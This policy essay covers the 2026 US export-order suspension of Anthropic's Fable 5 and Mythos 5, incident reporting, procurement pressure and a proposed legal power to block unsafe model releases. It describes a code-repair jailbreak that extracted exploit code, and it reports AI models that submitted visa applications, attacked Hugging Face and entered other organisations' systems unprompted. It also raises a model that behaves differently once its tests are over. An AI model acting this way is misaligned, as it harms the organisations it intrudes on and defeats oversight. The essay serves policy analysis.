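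Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter requirements for auditors might well bring it business, but the question is a good one. Nobody has the job of inspecting AI auditors and disciplining bad ones, as a board does for the auditors of public companies. Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and investors learned that its auditor had approved misleading accounts.

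In October, after the Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. But the task force warned against late notification without setting a deadline, so a company can't know what counts as late. If Larkfield discovered a five-day-old incident, its lawyers might reasonably worry that reporting it would get the company into more trouble than keeping quiet. A fixed deadline, counted from when the company discovered the incident, would remove that worry.

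The possibility of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but it also discourages them from writing openly about the ones they fail to prevent. After the attack on Hugging Face, plaintiffs filed a class action accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law. They argue that it is no defence that OpenAI's models acted on their own. OpenAI's detailed public account of the attack is useful to other developers, but may be just as useful to the plaintiffs.

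### Eighteen days in June

The administration put much stronger pressure on Anthropic in June. On 9 June the company released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defence.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had already worked with the company, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to test Fable's filters in the weeks before the launch. Together they spent thousands of hours trying to get past the filters, but none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned at the launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

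Officials then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a narrower way past the filters. The researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws in a piece of software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it.

Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. The order took effect immediately. The letter gave no details of the security concern, though officials described the jailbreak to the company orally. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After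 Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order formally covered foreigners, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that evening, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An online account might record a customer's email address, payment card and country, but a British engineer in Ohio can have an American card and address. Many people also use a model without an account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that companies build models into their own software, which may send a request on behalf of any employee. A hospital in Texas might use Fable in its scheduling system without Anthropic knowing which nurses are American.

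The reaction the next day was mostly hostile. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". He noted that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China was now keeping the best American models from Britain. But the security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

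Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with officials and Amazon. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

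On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers could use Fable again the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its other partners, including foreign ones.

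The Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published four commitments, which were to give the government more access to important new models and their safeguards before release, promptly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a shared voluntary standard for the industry. The company was already doing some of this work.

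### Was the order worth it?

Officials had good reasons to act quickly. Anthropic itself said Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model, and Fable was the same model behind filters. That Friday, nobody in government could be sure how widely the Amazon technique would work. If it had been a universal jailbreak, two more weeks of access could have let criminals break into many networks.

But if Anthropic's account is right, the order achieved little. It removed a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of abilities that attackers could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese developer. It also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the administration wanted to give a head start. The government has not published its evidence, so it may have known something that Anthropic did not. Still, officials could probably have learned much of this by asking the company to test other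 models over the weekend while it temporarily restricted the riskiest requests.

The order was also a poor match for the danger, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied with the order while leaving the technique available to American criminals. Officials ordered a ban on foreigners because they were using export-control law, which mainly concerns foreigners.

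### The law behind the order

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the letter most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Among other things, the law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call these notices "is-informed" letters. Officials have often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes before publishing a broader rule.

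Export law can also apply inside the United States. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign employee there, the law generally treats this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a "deemed export". This is how an export order could cover Anthropic's own staff. The usual rule excludes foreigners with permanent residence, but the letter is secret, so it is unclear whether this order exempted them.

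Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. There are reasons to doubt that the law allows such an order. An is-informed letter normally concerns specific buyers or destinations, but this one covered every foreigner, which Just Security calls unprecedented. The government's known concern was also hacking rather than weapons of mass destruction, although the secret letter might have linked hacking to such weapons or relied on another part of the law.

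Whether answering a question counts as an export is also debatable. Anthropic's customers send requests to its servers and receive text, but never the model's weights. The Commerce Department has previously advised that a company does not export software merely by letting a foreign customer use it on the company's own computers. Officials could reply that the answers sometimes contain controlled technology, such as an attack on a particular system. That argument would more easily justify controlling some answers than banning the whole model.

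Free speech might be another ground for a challenge. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of encryption software, and some courts began to treat computer code as protected speech. Officials relaxed most of the restrictions before the Supreme Court could decide the issue. A developer might argue that a ban on distributing a model's written answers raises a similar problem.

No court ruled on any of this, because Anthropic complied and the government withdrew the order. A lawsuit would have been difficult. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary law that lets companies challenge unreasonable agency actions in court, so Anthropic would have had to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. It would also have had to win quickly, because it was losing customers every week it was offline.

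The administration can therefore use this power again, and companies have little guidance on when it will. Just Security warns that unless the government considers broader safety rules, its only option may be to issue more private, one-off orders. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI agreed to officials' request to limit its release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. Since June, it has been hard to tell how much of the industry's cooperation is voluntary.

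### Pressure through contracts

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the letter arrived. The Defense Department wanted its AI suppliers to sign contracts allowing it to use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and refused to sign without them. In February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models.

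The Defense Department then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in February according to Just Security or early March according to Kahn. The label required the armed forces to stop using Anthropic's models and barred contractors from using them in their government work. Procurement law created such labels mainly for products that an adversary could sabotage or use for spying, so it was strange to apply one to an American company that had openly asked for two restrictions. Anthropic was challenging the label in federal court in June.

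The department had a reasonable argument about the contract itself. Military commanders answer to elected officials, and a supplier should not be able to decide which lawful operations they may carry out. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from somebody else. But the label went much further by also restricting what other companies could buy.

In June Trump extended this approach to the whole industry. NSPM-11 directs the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other relevant agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can do this either "for default" or "for convenience". An agency can end almost any contract for convenience, and usually pays for work already done. If it ends one for default, it is accusing the company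 of breaking the contract. The company may then have to pay the extra cost of replacing the contract, and will find it harder to win other government work.

The policies are broad and include adopting AI quickly, keeping it reliable and controllable, and preventing any company from disabling or substantially changing a system the government depends on. Crowell & Moring reads the last of these as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

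Suppose the armed forces use Heron to sort drone photographs, and Larkfield discovers that it mistakes one ambulance in fifty for a military truck. Larkfield wants to tell the Pentagon and ask it not to use Heron to choose targets until engineers fix the problem. This safety warning is also a request to limit how the government uses the product. After two or three such requests, an unfriendly official might conclude that Larkfield is trying to restrict government use. Larkfield could reply that the same memorandum requires reliable AI, and it should win that argument, but a sales manager who wants to keep the contract may prefer to avoid the dispute.

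Another order Trump signed on 20 November makes it harder for Congress to learn about such a warning. According to Crowell & Moring, federal contractors must immediately notify the White House and the contracting agency if Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If Larkfield reported the ambulance problem and the Pentagon ignored it, officials might therefore be able to stop the company from showing Congress its warning.

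### Who will report bad news?

The June order gave developers and outside researchers a reason to be careful about what they tell the government. Amazon's researchers did useful work by testing another company's filters, but their report led to the loss of a product for 18 days. The next researcher who finds a modest flaw might not report it to officials. A less scrupulous competitor might exaggerate a flaw in a rival's model.

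Distrust makes this worse. According to Kahn, Emil Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives before he took on the job of building the task force's reporting system. Anthropic's staff might hesitate to send him an early and possibly mistaken report about their own model.

However, developers kept sharing information after June. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the government about the weaknesses their models had found in widely used encryption. Anthropic also published four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Companies may have decided to keep the government informed because it can shut them down.

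This evidence is less reassuring than it looks. The encryption weaknesses were in other people's mathematics, and finding them made the companies' models look impressive. The break-ins were more embarrassing, but other organisations might have discovered and announced them anyway. The most useful information would be about dangers that only the developer knows, such as a model that passed its official tests and then behaved differently inside the company. If a developer has kept such a danger secret, the public record will not show it.

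### Access, speed and fairness

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that a developer is more useful to testers when it helps willingly than when it is forced to. A model's engineers know which of its abilities surprised them and where its safeguards are weak, but a company that fears an official's power may answer only the questions it has to. The agreements with CAISI also took effect without a new law, and the two sides can change them when the technology changes, whereas a regulation that specified how to test the models of 2024 would already be out of date.

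These are good reasons to keep the agreements, but they apply only to companies that want to cooperate. The accord has the same weakness, since a company can drop a moral obligation when a competitor gets ahead. The administration has shown that it does not think voluntary cooperation is always enough. It sent the June letter ten days after publishing an executive order that relied on cooperation.

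The letter shows why officials like having the power to give orders. They got both models off the market within hours, while negotiations over a voluntary suspension might have lasted for days. But officials had published no criteria for deciding that a jailbreak was serious enough to justify an order, so other developers could not tell how to avoid losing a model the same way. Officials also did not have to show Anthropic written evidence or give it a chance to respond beforehand, and they set no deadline for reviewing their decision.

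Anthropic has proposed criteria for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each one on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find it?

The Amazon technique would score low on the first question if, as Anthropic found, weaker models could do the same things. A method that unlocked all of Mythos's hacking skill with a single message would score high on at least the first three questions. Officials might disagree with Anthropic about the scores, but they would be arguing about the same questions. The government should not leave the criteria entirely to companies that may have to withdraw products because of them.

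### A legal power to block unsafe releases

In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the models returned, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It is unusual for a company to respond to a shutdown by asking Congress to make shutdowns lawful, though Anthropic's position is partly self-interested, because equal rules would also bind its competitors and make it harder for an unfriendly administration to single it out.

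Some opponents of such a law fear that officials would use a permanent power more often than an improvised one, and might use it to punish critics. Trump's treatment of Anthropic makes that fear reasonable. But the administration has already shown that it can take a model off the market without a new law. Congress could still require officials who do this to give reasons, meet deadlines and defend the decision in court. It could add these requirements to one of the several bills before it that would create a blocking power.

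Food law shows that an emergency power can be both quick and fair. In 2011 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration order a recall of food that is likely to cause serious illness or death. The agency must first give the company a chance to recall the food itself. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to immediately stop selling the food, but must offer it a hearing within two days.

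A similar law for AI could have worked well in June. On Friday evening, officials would have shown Anthropic the Amazon report and asked it to block the technique. If it refused, they could have ordered the block for all users, American or foreign, and suspended the whole model only if nothing narrower would work. By Sunday, Anthropic could have shown an independent official that other models did the same things. Officials would have had to defend the order with evidence or withdraw it, while most customers kept using Fable.

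The power might also make voluntary cooperation more reliable, because a company that knew officials could lawfully stop its release would have more reason to agree to a sensible request. Food companies, for example, nearly always recall products voluntarily, and the Food and Drug Administration did not issue its first mandatory food recall order until 2018, seven years after Congress gave it that power.
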